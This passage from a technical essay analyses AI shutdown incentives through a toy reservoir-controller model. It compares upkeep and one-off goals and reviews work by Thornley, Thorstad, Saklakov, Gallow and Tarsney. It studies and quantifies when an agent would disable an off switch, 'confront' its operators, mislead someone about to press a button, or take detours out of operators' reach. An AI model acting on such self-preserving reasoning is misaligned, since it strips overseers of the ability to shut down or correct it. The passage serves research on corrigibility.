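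which is the total price for an endless series of one-off goals, one due at each future step. Upkeep therefore commands a higher price than any single goal in the series, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

The table uses a hazard of 1 per cent and a one-off job with 100 steps to go. "Share lost" is the amount the machine would give up to remove the hazard, divided by the value of the hazard-free future. The last two columns give the longest detour worth taking. The machine takes a detour by leaving its task for $d$ steps, during which it earns nothing and stays out of the operator's reach, and the hazard is gone when it returns.

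| Discount factor | Price: upkeep | Price: one-off | Share lost: upkeep | Share lost: one-off | Detour: upkeep | Detour: one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.00002 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 0.232 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 68 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 909 | 0.574 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 2,396 | 1,005 |
| 0.9999 | 9,901 | 0.628 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 46,148 | 10,050 |

A detour multiplies the value of the hazard-free future by $\gamma^d$, so it is worth taking as long as $\gamma^d$ exceeds the share of value that would survive the hazard. This gives

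$$d_{\text{upkeep}}<\frac{\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}}{\ln\gamma},\qquad d_{\text{one-off}}<\frac{N\ln(1-p)}{\ln\gamma}.$$

In every row, the upkeep goal would give up far more reward than the one-off goal to avoid shutdown. The one-off goal loses a larger share of its value and accepts a longer detour at $\gamma=0.99$, but the upkeep goal does at $\gamma=0.999$. These two measures always rank the goals the same way, since the length of the detour depends only on $\gamma$ and the share lost. The ranking reverses at $\gamma\approx0.9943$, an effective horizon of about 174 steps. Below that, the upkeep machine gets much of its value from the next few dozen steps, when the operator probably hasn't pressed the switch yet, while the one-off machine's whole reward arrives at step 100, after a hundred chances of interruption.

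This reversal arises partly from comparing a job still far from done with upkeep already under way. Suppose instead that both machines start 100 steps from the band, and one only has to reach it while the other also has to hold it. The upkeep machine must then survive the same 100 steps and everything after them. It loses 82 per cent of its value to the hazard at $\gamma=0.99$ and 97 per cent at $\gamma=0.999$, and its longest detours rise to about 168 and 3,400 steps respectively. With equal starting points, upkeep gives the stronger incentive on all three measures, whatever the discount factor.

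If filling the reservoir earned a reward of 1,000 instead of 1, the one-off goal would give up 232 to avoid shutdown at $\gamma=0.99$, well above the upkeep goal's 49.75. At $\gamma=0.999$ the one-off goal would give up 574, and the upkeep goal would again give up more, at 909. A larger reward only moves this switch to a higher $\gamma$, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows past any fixed reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

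### Saklakov's threshold, and attempts that can fail

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes almost the same calculation in a single-author preprint. His agent is an artificial general intelligence that earns a fixed reward per step and faces a fixed probability of shutdown. It can "confront" its operators at a one-time cost $C$, which always succeeds and makes it permanently safe. With a reward of 1 per step, confrontation pays if $C$ is below

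$$C^*=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.01$ this is 48.75, exactly one step's reward below the 49.75 in the table, because his agent earns nothing during the step in which it confronts the operators.

That lost step also explains his threshold for patience. When $C=0$, confrontation is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt p)/(1-p)$, or $1/(1+\sqrt p)$. For $p=0.01$ this is about 0.91. If confrontation took no time, any $\gamma$ above 0 would be enough.

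Saklakov's formulas are right, but some of his accompanying claims are too strong. He cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that almost all reward functions favour preventing shutdown, with exceptions of arbitrarily small probability. Their theorems show only that a majority do, and in the six-state reservoir one permutation in six still ends in Off. He also describes an agent with $\gamma=0.5$, $p=0.5$ and no cost as roughly indifferent, although by his own figures it would lose a quarter of its value by confronting.

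Two of the assumptions matter more. The probability $p$ stays fixed, although operators who noticed the attempt would presumably reach for the switch. Saklakov does analyse a game in which humans who expect a takeover shut the agent down first, but he keeps the agent's incentive fixed there as well. The other assumption, certain success, is easy to relax. Suppose an attempt takes one unpaid step, succeeds with probability $q$, and otherwise ends in immediate shutdown. The upkeep machine should try if

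$$q\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)},$$

and the one-off machine if $q\,\gamma^{N+1}>\gamma^N(1-p)^N$. With $p=0.01$ and $N=100$, the lowest acceptable chances of success are as follows.

| Discount factor | Upkeep | One-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 36.6% |
| 0.9999 | 1.0% | 36.6% |

However patient it is, the one-off machine rejects any attempt to disable the switch that has less than a 36.6 per cent chance of success, because it already has that chance of finishing its task if it leaves the switch alone. An upkeep machine has no such minimum, and a patient enough one would accept near-certain shutdown for a small chance of permanent safety.

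Any recurring hazard reduces the value of strict upkeep to 0, so a machine with this goal has nothing to lose and would take any gamble that might remove the hazard, however unlikely it was to succeed.

### A hazard that nobody can remove

Pumps wear out, and dams sometimes fail. Let $h$ be the probability per step that the machine is lost to something that neither it nor anyone else can prevent. Every future reward then carries an extra factor of $1-h$ per step, so the machine plans as if its discount factor were $\gamma(1-h)$. This never exceeds $1-h$, however patient the machine is. The upkeep price becomes

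$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)(1-p)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac1h-\frac{1}{h+p-hp}\qquad(\gamma\to1).$$

The limit is finite and below $1/h$. With $p=0.01$, it is 909 for $h=0.001$, 49.75 for $h=0.01$ and 0.83 for $h=0.1$. These match the table's values for $\gamma=0.999$, 0.99 and 0.9, because a perfectly patient machine with a one-in-a-thousand breakdown rate behaves like an unbreakable one with $\gamma=0.999$. When $h=0.1$, the machine gains little by removing the operator's switch because it is ten times likelier to break down than to be switched off.

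Discounting can be read as a constant chance of ending. For one-off goals, Chatterjee and colleagues treat this as a random deadline for reaching the target. An unremovable hazard brings that deadline forward. For the one-off goal with 100 steps to go, a hazard of $h=0.001$ only lowers the limiting amount given up to avoid shutdown from 0.634 to 0.574. The same hazard makes strict upkeep worth 0 with or without the operator's switch, so the machine has no reason to touch the switch.

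The cap on the upkeep price is fragile, though. It requires $h$ to stay above some positive level forever. Suppose the chance of breakdown is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The probability of surviving all of them is

$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots=\tfrac12,$$

so even after a dangerous start the hazard-free future is worth at least half of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the price again has no limit.

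Uncertainty about $h$ has the same effect. A machine that assigns 99 per cent probability to $h=0.001$ and 1 per cent to $h=0$ should give up at least 1 per cent of what an unbreakable machine would give up to avoid shutdown. At $\gamma=0.999999$, that 1 per cent is nearly 10,000. If the machine can lower $h$ itself, by keeping spare parts or a backup of its software, then $h$ is removable, at least in part. Halving it from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles the value of a perfectly patient machine's future, provided the operator can no longer switch the machine off.

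### Thornley's theorems

All of these amounts depend on assuming a numerical reward and exponential discounting. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) assumes much less. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, most of which sound innocuous.

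In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. Its choice changes only the probability that the button gets pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it doesn't care about manipulation in itself. It also assumes that an agent that prefers X to Y wants a higher chance of X. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

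In this setting, an agent gives up nothing by preventing shutdown, so even the slightest preference for staying on leads it to do so. Both of the reservoir machine's goals give it that preference before the water reaches the band, so the theorem can't rank them by how much the machine would give up to avoid shutdown.

The Second Theorem explains why such preferences are common. It adds Completeness, the condition that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts over a short or a long run and, for runs of the same length, prefers more facts to fewer. With 0 to 5 facts possible in each run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in either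 to 3 in the other.

An undiscounted machine with either reservoir goal is about as indifferent to length in itself as this theorem permits. The upkeep goal depends on how many steps the water spends in the band, and the one-off goal depends on whether the water ever got there. An earlier shutdown nearly always means fewer steps in the band, but it doesn't affect a one-off goal that is already complete.

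The Third Theorem, which covers cases where the agent must give something up to manipulate, assumes some patience. In some situation, the agent is willing to give up an amount $e$ now for a larger amount later, and unwilling to take an extra $e$ now if it leads to a large enough loss later. Thornley calls this Minimal Patience, and thinks an agent without it would appear to flail wildly. By Completeness, the agent either prefers a future in which it keeps running to one in which it shuts down at the later step, prefers the shutdown future, or is indifferent between them.

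- If the agent prefers to keep running, it likes the future in which it pays $e$ and gains more later better still. By transitivity, it would pay $e$ now to be running later.
- If it prefers shutdown, it would forgo an extra $e$ now to be shut down later, because the alternative is a future even worse than the one it already disliked.
- If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

His example uses the fact-finder again. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it also doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after an idle step, it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. With exponential discounting, $\gamma$ only has to be above 0.495 for this to happen. At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent would give up as many as 99 facts.

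Thornley concludes that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button, and that this creates a trade-off because patience also helps make an agent useful. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, restates this trade-off in arguing that technical feasibility limits what regulation of autonomous systems can achieve, much as the physics of braking limits how fast a train can stop.

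But the theorem compares a present sacrifice with a later surplus of fixed size, so it doesn't imply that the acceptable sacrifice grows without limit. If the surplus is 100 units and comes 50 steps later, an exponential discounter would give up at most 60.5 units for it at $\gamma=0.99$ and 95.1 at $\gamma=0.999$, and never more than 100. For an upkeep goal, the acceptable sacrifice grows without limit because the later surpluses never end, so the growth depends on the goal as well as on patience.

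A pure one-off goal may fall outside the Third Theorem. It gives a reward of 1 once or nothing, so the machine cannot accept less at one step in return for more at another. An upkeep goal allows such trades. For example, the machine can let the water leave the band for one step while it repairs a valve, and gain ten steps in the band later. Thornley notes in a footnote that his proof still works when the losses and gains are spread over several steps, as they are here. The one-off machine still takes long detours to avoid shutdown, as the table shows, and so reaches its goal later.

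Thornley considers whether the cost of tampering might deter agents. With a one-off goal, any cost above 1, the reward for the job, deters the machine at every discount factor. A trained aversion to touching the button does too, if it is worth more than 1 to the machine. But with an upkeep goal, no fixed cost or aversion deters every patient machine. For both goals, Thornley also has other doubts about trained aversions. An agent trained not to block the button might still mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy, or recruit another agent to block it.

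The remaining option is impatience, which he finds promising but limited. If tampering forfeits ten steps' worth of reward and the hazard of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, an upkeep machine leaves the switch alone as long as $\gamma$ is below about 0.973, which corresponds to a horizon of about 37 steps. Such a controller would be safe by this measure but poor at saving water for a dry season a thousand steps away.

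### Replies to the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the First Theorem leaves out the request that usually comes before a shutdown. His dog would rather eat what it finds on the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked, since the request is evidence that continuing could be harmful. An agent that cares about human wishes will also distinguish tampering with a button after someone has asked it to shut down from tampering with it when no one has, so it violates the condition that manipulation doesn't matter in itself.

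This seems right for agents that have such a concern, but the reservoir machine has none. Its reward depends only on the water, so it treats a request mainly as a sign that the operator is about to act. If the request raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5, the most reward the machine would give up to remove the hazard at $\gamma=0.99$ rises from 49.75 to 98. Thorstad replies that anyone who assumes such indifference to human wishes should argue for it. That is a fair point about real systems, but it doesn't change the calculation for a pure upkeep goal.

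A patient upkeep machine may refuse to shut down even if it gives some weight to harm. Suppose it learns from the shutdown request that continuing to run will cause a single accident, which it values at −200 in present terms. At $\gamma=0.99$ the remaining upkeep is worth 99, so it shuts down. At $\gamma=0.999$ the upkeep is worth 999, so it keeps running. If the harm instead recurs at −2 per step, it outweighs the upkeep reward at every discount factor. The machine's choice can therefore depend on whether it treats harm as a one-time loss or a continuing one.

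Thorstad also narrows the question to whether agents will shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, since arguments for existential risk depend on the answer. A pump controller that disables its own switch would be a nuisance, but wouldn't count. He separately objects that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem treats all training-compatible goals as equally likely. He points out that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because the situation is new. Like his objection to counting permutations, this concerns which goals agents are likely to have.

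Thornley has proposed dropping Completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent gives up nothing to prolong its run, whichever goal it has. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen, Thornley and others trained along these lines to collect coins in small grid worlds. In his example, pressing a button lengthens the game from two steps to five, and a trained agent chooses randomly between the two lengths while collecting as many coins as possible within each. It therefore collects fewer coins on average than an agent that always picks the longer game. Thorstad calls this a "safety tax" and notes that adding coins to the longer game can make the loss arbitrarily large.

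A machine trained not to prefer longer runs gives up much more on one reservoir goal than on the other. Suppose it can run for either 100 or 10,000 steps and picks at random. If its goal is to fill the reservoir, which takes 50 steps, it loses nothing because both runs are long enough. If its goal is to hold the water in the band, it averages 5,050 steps of upkeep instead of 10,000. The training therefore sacrifices the least where the machine had the least incentive to run longer.

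*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) recasts the problem as a game in which a human issues shutdown instructions and a robot can block or cause its own shutdown. Under non-Archimedean utility, no amount of one good can make up for the smallest loss of another. If obedience outranked the water in this way, no amount of upkeep would be enough to make the machine disobey. The machine might then be too cautious, since it would let the reservoir run dry to reduce an already tiny chance of disobeying.

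### How long the incentive lasts

A working upkeep machine has as much to lose at step 10,000 as at step 1, whereas the incentive for a one-off goal changes as the job proceeds. The table shows this change at $\gamma=0.99$. The middle column shows how much an agent would give up to remove a 1 per cent hazard of shutdown. The last column shows how much it would give up to prevent a shutdown that is about to happen, if there is no further hazard afterwards.

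| Steps left in the one-off job | Removing a 1% hazard | Preventing an imminent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.232 | 0.366 |
| 69 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.904 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0 (job done) | 0 | 0 |

The upkeep machine would give up as much as 49.75 units of reward to remove the general hazard of shutdown and 99 to avoid an imminent shutdown, and these amounts stay the same at every step. The one-off machine would give up the most to remove the general hazard when it has 69 steps to go. With more steps left, it discounts the reward more heavily, and with fewer, the operator has less time to interrupt it. It would give up the most to avoid an imminent shutdown just before it finishes, and nothing one step later.

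This indifference depends on the machine knowing that the job is done. In an MDP the agent always knows, because it sees the state, but a real machine relies on a gauge that may be wrong. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises a well-known argument about this uncertainty from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Once an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips seems to have made them, it will always find it more valuable to become a little more certain that there are ten than to stop. Even a goal that looks self-limiting could therefore lead the agent to take over ever more resources.

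The argument works if checking is free and can lead to a repair. Suppose the machine assigns a 10 per cent probability to the gauge being wrong. Each check takes one step and has an even chance of finding the fault if there is one, in which case the machine fixes it and earns its reward of 1. Without discounting, the first check is worth 0.05. After a clean result, that probability falls to about 5.3 per cent, and after a second to 2.7 per cent. It never reaches zero, so every further check is worth something and the machine never has a reason to stop.

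The machine also has little reason to stay switched on, because further checking, no matter how much it does, can't be worth more than its present doubt. After six clean results that doubt is 0.17 per cent, so the machine would give up at most 0.0017 to avoid shutdown. This amount is tiny, but it is all the value the machine has left to gain, so the incentive is total when measured as a share of remaining value. Bostrom's case is alarming because the agent has nothing else to weigh against this tiny value.

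Suppose each step of operation carries a small penalty $c$, which the machine can avoid by switching itself off. It then checks only while the chance of finding a fault exceeds $c$. In the example, it stops checking after six clean results if $c$ is 0.001, and after 16 if $c$ is a thousand times smaller. If checks become less informative over time, so that the doubt falls only as $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ checks, the machine still stops, but after about 9 checks and a little over 300, respectively.

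The per-step penalty $c$ has to be small enough for the job to be worth starting. A patient machine with 100 steps to go needs $c$ below 0.01. The machine also has to be able to switch itself off. Otherwise the penalty continues forever after the job is done, adding up to about $c/(1-\gamma)$, and a patient machine would go to growing lengths to get someone to press the shutdown button.

The machine might avoid the penalty for checking by building a helper to check for it, so the penalty would have to cover helpers too. Another remedy is a deadline. If the machine is rewarded only when the reservoir is full by nightfall, nothing it discovers the next morning can earn it any reward, except in the unlikely case that its clock is wrong. Upkeep can also have a fixed term. If the machine is rewarded for only the next 1,000 steps, it would never give up more than 1,000 units of reward to avoid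 shutdown.

A small reward for each step the agent keeps running has the opposite effect, for the same reason that always-positive rewards produce survival bias. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, adding 1 to the reward in every state changes the policy from trying to reach the target to staying away from it for as long as possible. A one-off goal with a bonus for every step spent on the job is therefore an upkeep goal, where the thing to be kept going is the job itself.

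For the reservoir machine, a running penalty of 0.001 per step lowers the net reward for upkeep from 1 to 0.999. At $\gamma=0.99$, the most reward the machine would give up to remove the hazard falls from 49.75 to 49.70. The penalty doesn't change what the machine does. It would stop only if the penalty exceeded what it adds by running, which can depend on $\gamma$. In the slowly decaying reservoir, the water has a 1 per cent chance per step of leaving the band for good once the pump stops. If the penalty for running the pump is 0.6 per step, then at $\gamma=0.99$ running on is worth 39.6 and leaving the water alone is worth about 49, so the machine switches itself off. At $\gamma=0.999$ the two values are about 400 and 90, so it stays on.

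## When upkeep requires keeping options open

An agent that shuts down loses all its options, so in the power-seeking theorems avoiding shutdown is one case of keeping options open. But an agent with an upkeep goal can need to avoid shutdown without needing its other options. Suppose the water stands at level 2 and a fault leaves the machine with gentle pumping as its only action, which can hold the water at that level forever. The fault doesn't change the value of the machine's future under the upkeep goal, because the machine was going to hold level 2 anyway.

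With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, however, POWER at level 2 falls from 6/7, when the machine could settle in any of the six states, to 1/2 after the fault, the same as the POWER of Off. Yet at $\gamma=0.99$ the upkeep goal gives the stuck machine 99 units of future reward and a machine in Off none.

This is not a contradiction, because POWER averages over many possible goals, some of which reward level 0 or level 4. By Corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular 1-cycle, but this is also a comparison across goals. An agent with a single known upkeep goal may well enter one 1-cycle and stay there permanently.

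The two incentives can conflict. Suppose the fault also disconnects the operator's switch, which the operator would otherwise have pressed with probability 0.01 per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the machine then gains 49.75 units from the fault, even though the fault leaves it with only one option.

### The viability kernel

An upkeep agent needs to stay among the states from which it can hold the target T forever. Mathematicians call this set the viability kernel of T. In a finite model with deterministic transitions, we can find it by starting with all the states in T, removing any state from which every action leads outside the remaining set, and repeating the removal until no more states drop out.

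In the original reservoir no state drops out, since the machine can stay at level 2 or level 3. Suppose now that the machine needs fuel. Its tank holds two units, and each step of pumping, gentle or hard, burns one. Refuelling fills the tank but takes a step, during which the water falls one level. A state now records both the water level and the fuel, so the band has six states.

The machine can't hold the band from level 2 with an empty tank, because the water falls to level 1 whether the machine refuels or idles. It can hold the band from the other five states. For example, from level 3 with an empty tank, the machine can refuel and arrive at level 2 with a full tank, then pump hard to return to level 3, and repeat this forever. The machine can still hold the band even though none of the states in it is a 1-cycle any more.

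The machine can also make the mistake of idling at level 3 with an empty tank. The water is still in the band on the next step, but the machine can no longer keep it there, so strict upkeep is certain to fail. Under ordinary upkeep, the machine loses only one step's reward if it refuels at once, because it then reaches level 1 with a full tank and can pump straight back up to level 2.

Inside the kernel, extra options add no value under either goal. Any policy that never leaves the kernel receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so all such policies are equally good, however many other options they give up.

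When transitions are uncertain, a guarantee requires an action that keeps every possible outcome in the remaining set. If an operator can press the off switch at any step, no action does this, so the kernel is empty. Removing the switch restores the kernel. The upkeep machine therefore has a reason to care about the switch, but not about the water levels it never uses.

### Ten kinds of disturbance

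Real regulators face storms, leaks, blocked intakes and power cuts, so they may need many options. Suppose a disturbance arrives with probability 0.1 at each step. It is equally likely to be any of ten kinds, and each kind needs its own response. A machine with all ten responses holds the band without interruption. If it loses one response, the probability that it meets a disturbance it can't handle is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ per step.

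Suppose also that a single unanswered disturbance puts the water out of the band for good. The failure risk then plays the same part as the shutdown hazard did earlier, and at $\gamma=0.99$ upkeep is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times0.99}\approx 50.3$$

instead of 100. The table gives the values for smaller sets of responses, and compares them with a one-off task that has 100 steps to go.

| Responses available | Failure risk per step | Upkeep, γ = 0.99 | Upkeep, γ = 0.999 | One-off task, γ = 0.99 |
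|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.366 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 0.134 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.00001 |

The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby stated the general principle in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. A regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has at least as many responses as there are disturbances that need different responses.

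The last response is by far the most valuable. At $\gamma=0.99$, going from nine responses to ten adds almost 50 units to the upkeep goal, while going from none to one adds about 0.9. In the POWER calculations, each extra option adds less than the one before. The average best of $n$ uniform draws is $n/(n+1)$, so a second option adds 0.17 and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. An upkeep machine therefore needs responses that together cover every disturbance, rather than more options in general. If one sluice gate deals with three of the ten disturbances, eight responses are enough.

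A missing response affects the one-off task in the same way as the shutdown hazard did. The task's loss stays below one unit of reward, unlike the loss for upkeep, and the incentive to keep the response ends when the task does. In the formulation of Chatterjee and colleagues, the process stops when it reaches either the target or the cemetery set, so there are no later decisions in which a response could matter.

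The difference is clearer when disturbances are rare. If a disturbance arrives once in 10,000 steps on average, a machine with a 100-step task has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it, and might reasonably do without the response. An upkeep machine with $\gamma=0.9999$ would lose half its value without that response.

These figures depend on failure being permanent. If an unanswered disturbance causes only a five-step outage, a machine with nine responses is worth about 95 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 952 at $\gamma=0.999$. The loss still grows with patience, from 5 units to 48, but stays below 5 per cent of the total.

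They also leave out the reward lost by keeping a response ready. If keeping the tenth response lowers reward by $c$ per step, the upkeep machine should keep it when $c$ is below about 0.50 at $\gamma=0.99$ and below about 0.91 at $\gamma=0.999$. For the one-off task, $c$ has to be below about 0.004 at $\gamma=0.99$, and this limit never exceeds 0.0063, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

### A short outage or a lasting risk

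Suppose the machine has nine responses and could install the tenth, but only by stopping work. Under option A it accepts an outage of five steps and is then safe forever. Under option B it carries on without an outage, and keeps the 0.01 risk of permanent loss at every step. The values under the ordinary upkeep goal are

$$V_A=\frac{\gamma^5}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_B=\frac{1}{1-0.99\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | Option A | Option B |
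|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.96 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| 0.99 | 95.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 995 | 91 |

The machine switches from B to A near $\gamma=0.96$, a horizon of about 25 steps. At any higher $\gamma$, it stops to acquire the missing response.

Under strict upkeep, options A and B tie with each other and with switching the machine off, because each has probability 0 of staying in the band forever. Option A leaves the band at once. Option B stays in it for $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$, which tends to 0 as $t$ grows. A designer who wants strictness but can tolerate a bad start could use the formula "eventually reach the band and remain there forever", which A satisfies with probability 1 and B with probability 0.

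Another solution is to judge strict upkeep over long but finite runs. For a safety objective, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues say that one strategy overtakes another if, at every run length beyond some point, it is less likely to have reached the bad state. By this test B overtakes A, since its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is about 0.00004 and A's is 0. A machine with a strict goal therefore picks B, while an extremely patient machine with an ordinary upkeep goal picks A, even though both are meant to keep the same water in the same band.

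The strict machine isn't cautious in other respects. Suppose option C carries a 50 per cent chance of immediate and permanent failure, and otherwise lowers the risk from 0.01 to 0.005 per step. It lasts $t$ steps with probability $0.5\times0.995^t$, which exceeds $0.99^t$ from $t=138$ onwards, so C overtakes B. Under ordinary upkeep C is worth

$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.995\gamma},$$

which is below the value of B at every discount factor under 1. (At $\gamma=0.99$ the two are 33 and 50.) Judged over long runs, then, strict upkeep gives a stronger incentive to acquire responses than ordinary upkeep does, provided the machine can acquire them without a certain lapse.

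This comparison depends only on the long-run survival rate per step. For larger models, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues compute that rate as the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix with the bad state's row and column removed. They show that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, a single fixed rule overtakes every other rule that depends only on the current state. In some specially built examples, however, every strategy is overtaken by another.

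Average optimality has the same problem as strict upkeep if the machine can't avoid permanent failure. Suppose it can only choose between a failure risk of 0.01 per step and one of 0.001. Either way, the water eventually leaves the band for good, so the long-run average reward is 0. The Blackwell reading still distinguishes the two choices, because the expected number of steps in the band is 100 at the higher risk and 1,000 at the lower. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also point to quasi-stationary distributions, which describe where a process tends to be given that it has not failed yet. These keep the information that the RSD loses when all its weight moves to the failed state.

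### Options under randomly chosen goals

The goal in the reservoir example is known, and keeping options open matters because of the disturbances. When the goal is unknown, the case for keeping options open has to rest on probabilities. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines how strong a case they make. It imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to each complete way the world might go. The numbers are independent random draws, each distributed symmetrically around the same average. Given any two acts with different expected consequences, each is then equally likely to be the better one by Sia's desires.

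With three or more acts, some biases appear. If the draws also follow a normal distribution with a common spread, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Averaging over many possible outcomes pulls an act's expected value towards the middle, so that act is less often the best or the worst. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes, with all five outcomes different. Sia picks the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent.

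Gallow finds another bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In his example, Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes, all equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first with probability 1/5 and waits with probability 4/5. He argues that the bias appears whether she commits to a plan at the start or reconsiders each day, though its size may differ between the two in other games.

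But he shows that this is not a bias towards survival. In a second game, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia who commits to a plan is much more likely to play on the first round than to take the safe option.

Random goals can favour keeping options open even when that puts survival at risk, but the upkeep machine would choose survival over extra options. If the safe option means holding the band forever, playing one round first leaves the machine with at most 5/6 of the value, and the extra choices bring it no benefit.

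Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her current desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose the first prize. If the three possible outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her current desires about two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the wider claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In the reservoir model, a change of goal that led the machine to drain the water would be another disturbance, and the steps lost to it would count the same under the present goal as any other lost steps.

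None of these biases makes an act likely. Gallow uses "bias" to mean a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing a given act from $n$ acts, and he finds no such general bias towards self-preservation, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. He also distinguishes between something being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad draws the same distinction using the example of robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

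Sia's desires have no particular structure in time, whereas upkeep and one-off goals do. A run of ten steps has 1,024 possible patterns of being in or out of the band, and an upkeep goal ranks them by their discounted number of steps in the band. Desires drawn independently at random would almost never produce this ranking, or that of a one-off goal, which depends on how early the band is first reached. Gallow's odds therefore describe agents whose goals we know nothing about, and we can't use them to tell which of the two goals gives the stronger reason to keep options open.

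His model also lets Sia care about how an outcome came about. With three acts available, she then has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one, because she might like the act itself. The reservoir machine's reward depends only on the water, so this minimum doesn't apply to it.

### Why power only partly orders choices

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a somewhat more favourable view of the link between power and random goals. Tarsney notes that the theorems about MDPs assume a discounted sum of rewards, and he replaces this with finite decision trees and any utility function over their final outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it could bring about by some strategy, and a larger set means more power.

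"Larger" can mean several things. If one set contains everything in another and more, an agent with a random utility function is likelier to choose the position with the larger set. If the larger set surrounds the smaller one, so that the agent can improve on each of the smaller set's lotteries in any direction, it chooses the larger set with probability 1. Tarsney also allows rearranging the outcomes before comparing the sets, much as Turner and colleagues do with rewards. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly likelier if that set surrounds the rearranged copy of the smaller one.

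Survival fits this scheme quite well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing.

The scheme also explains why the stuck machine at the start of this section loses nothing. Its only lottery gives "in the band forever" with certainty. That lottery is at a corner of the space of lotteries, so no set of lotteries can surround it. More options could never make the machine worse off, but they aren't guaranteed to make it better off.

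For many pairs of positions, neither position's set contains the other's, even after we rearrange the outcomes. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will choose unless we know more about their goals. His proof uses a choice between two abilities. With ten outcomes, the first ability lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it triple the weight of any one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

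An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first ability, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the second gives it one with probability 11/12. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the second ability, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/9 to 1/4. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please".

For a target that covers $k$ of the ten outcomes, the chances of success are

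$$\frac{k}{9}\ \text{(rule one out)},\qquad \frac{k+2}{12}\ \text{(triple one)},$$

which are equal at $k=6$. A machine with a narrow band should choose to triple an outcome, and one with a wide band should choose to rule one out. This is true of a one-off goal decided by a single draw, and of ordinary upkeep if there is a fresh draw at every step. Strict upkeep depends on the difference far more at $k=9$, where ruling out the one bad outcome keeps the water in the band forever, while tripling a good one leaves a 1/12 risk at every step and hence certain failure in the end.

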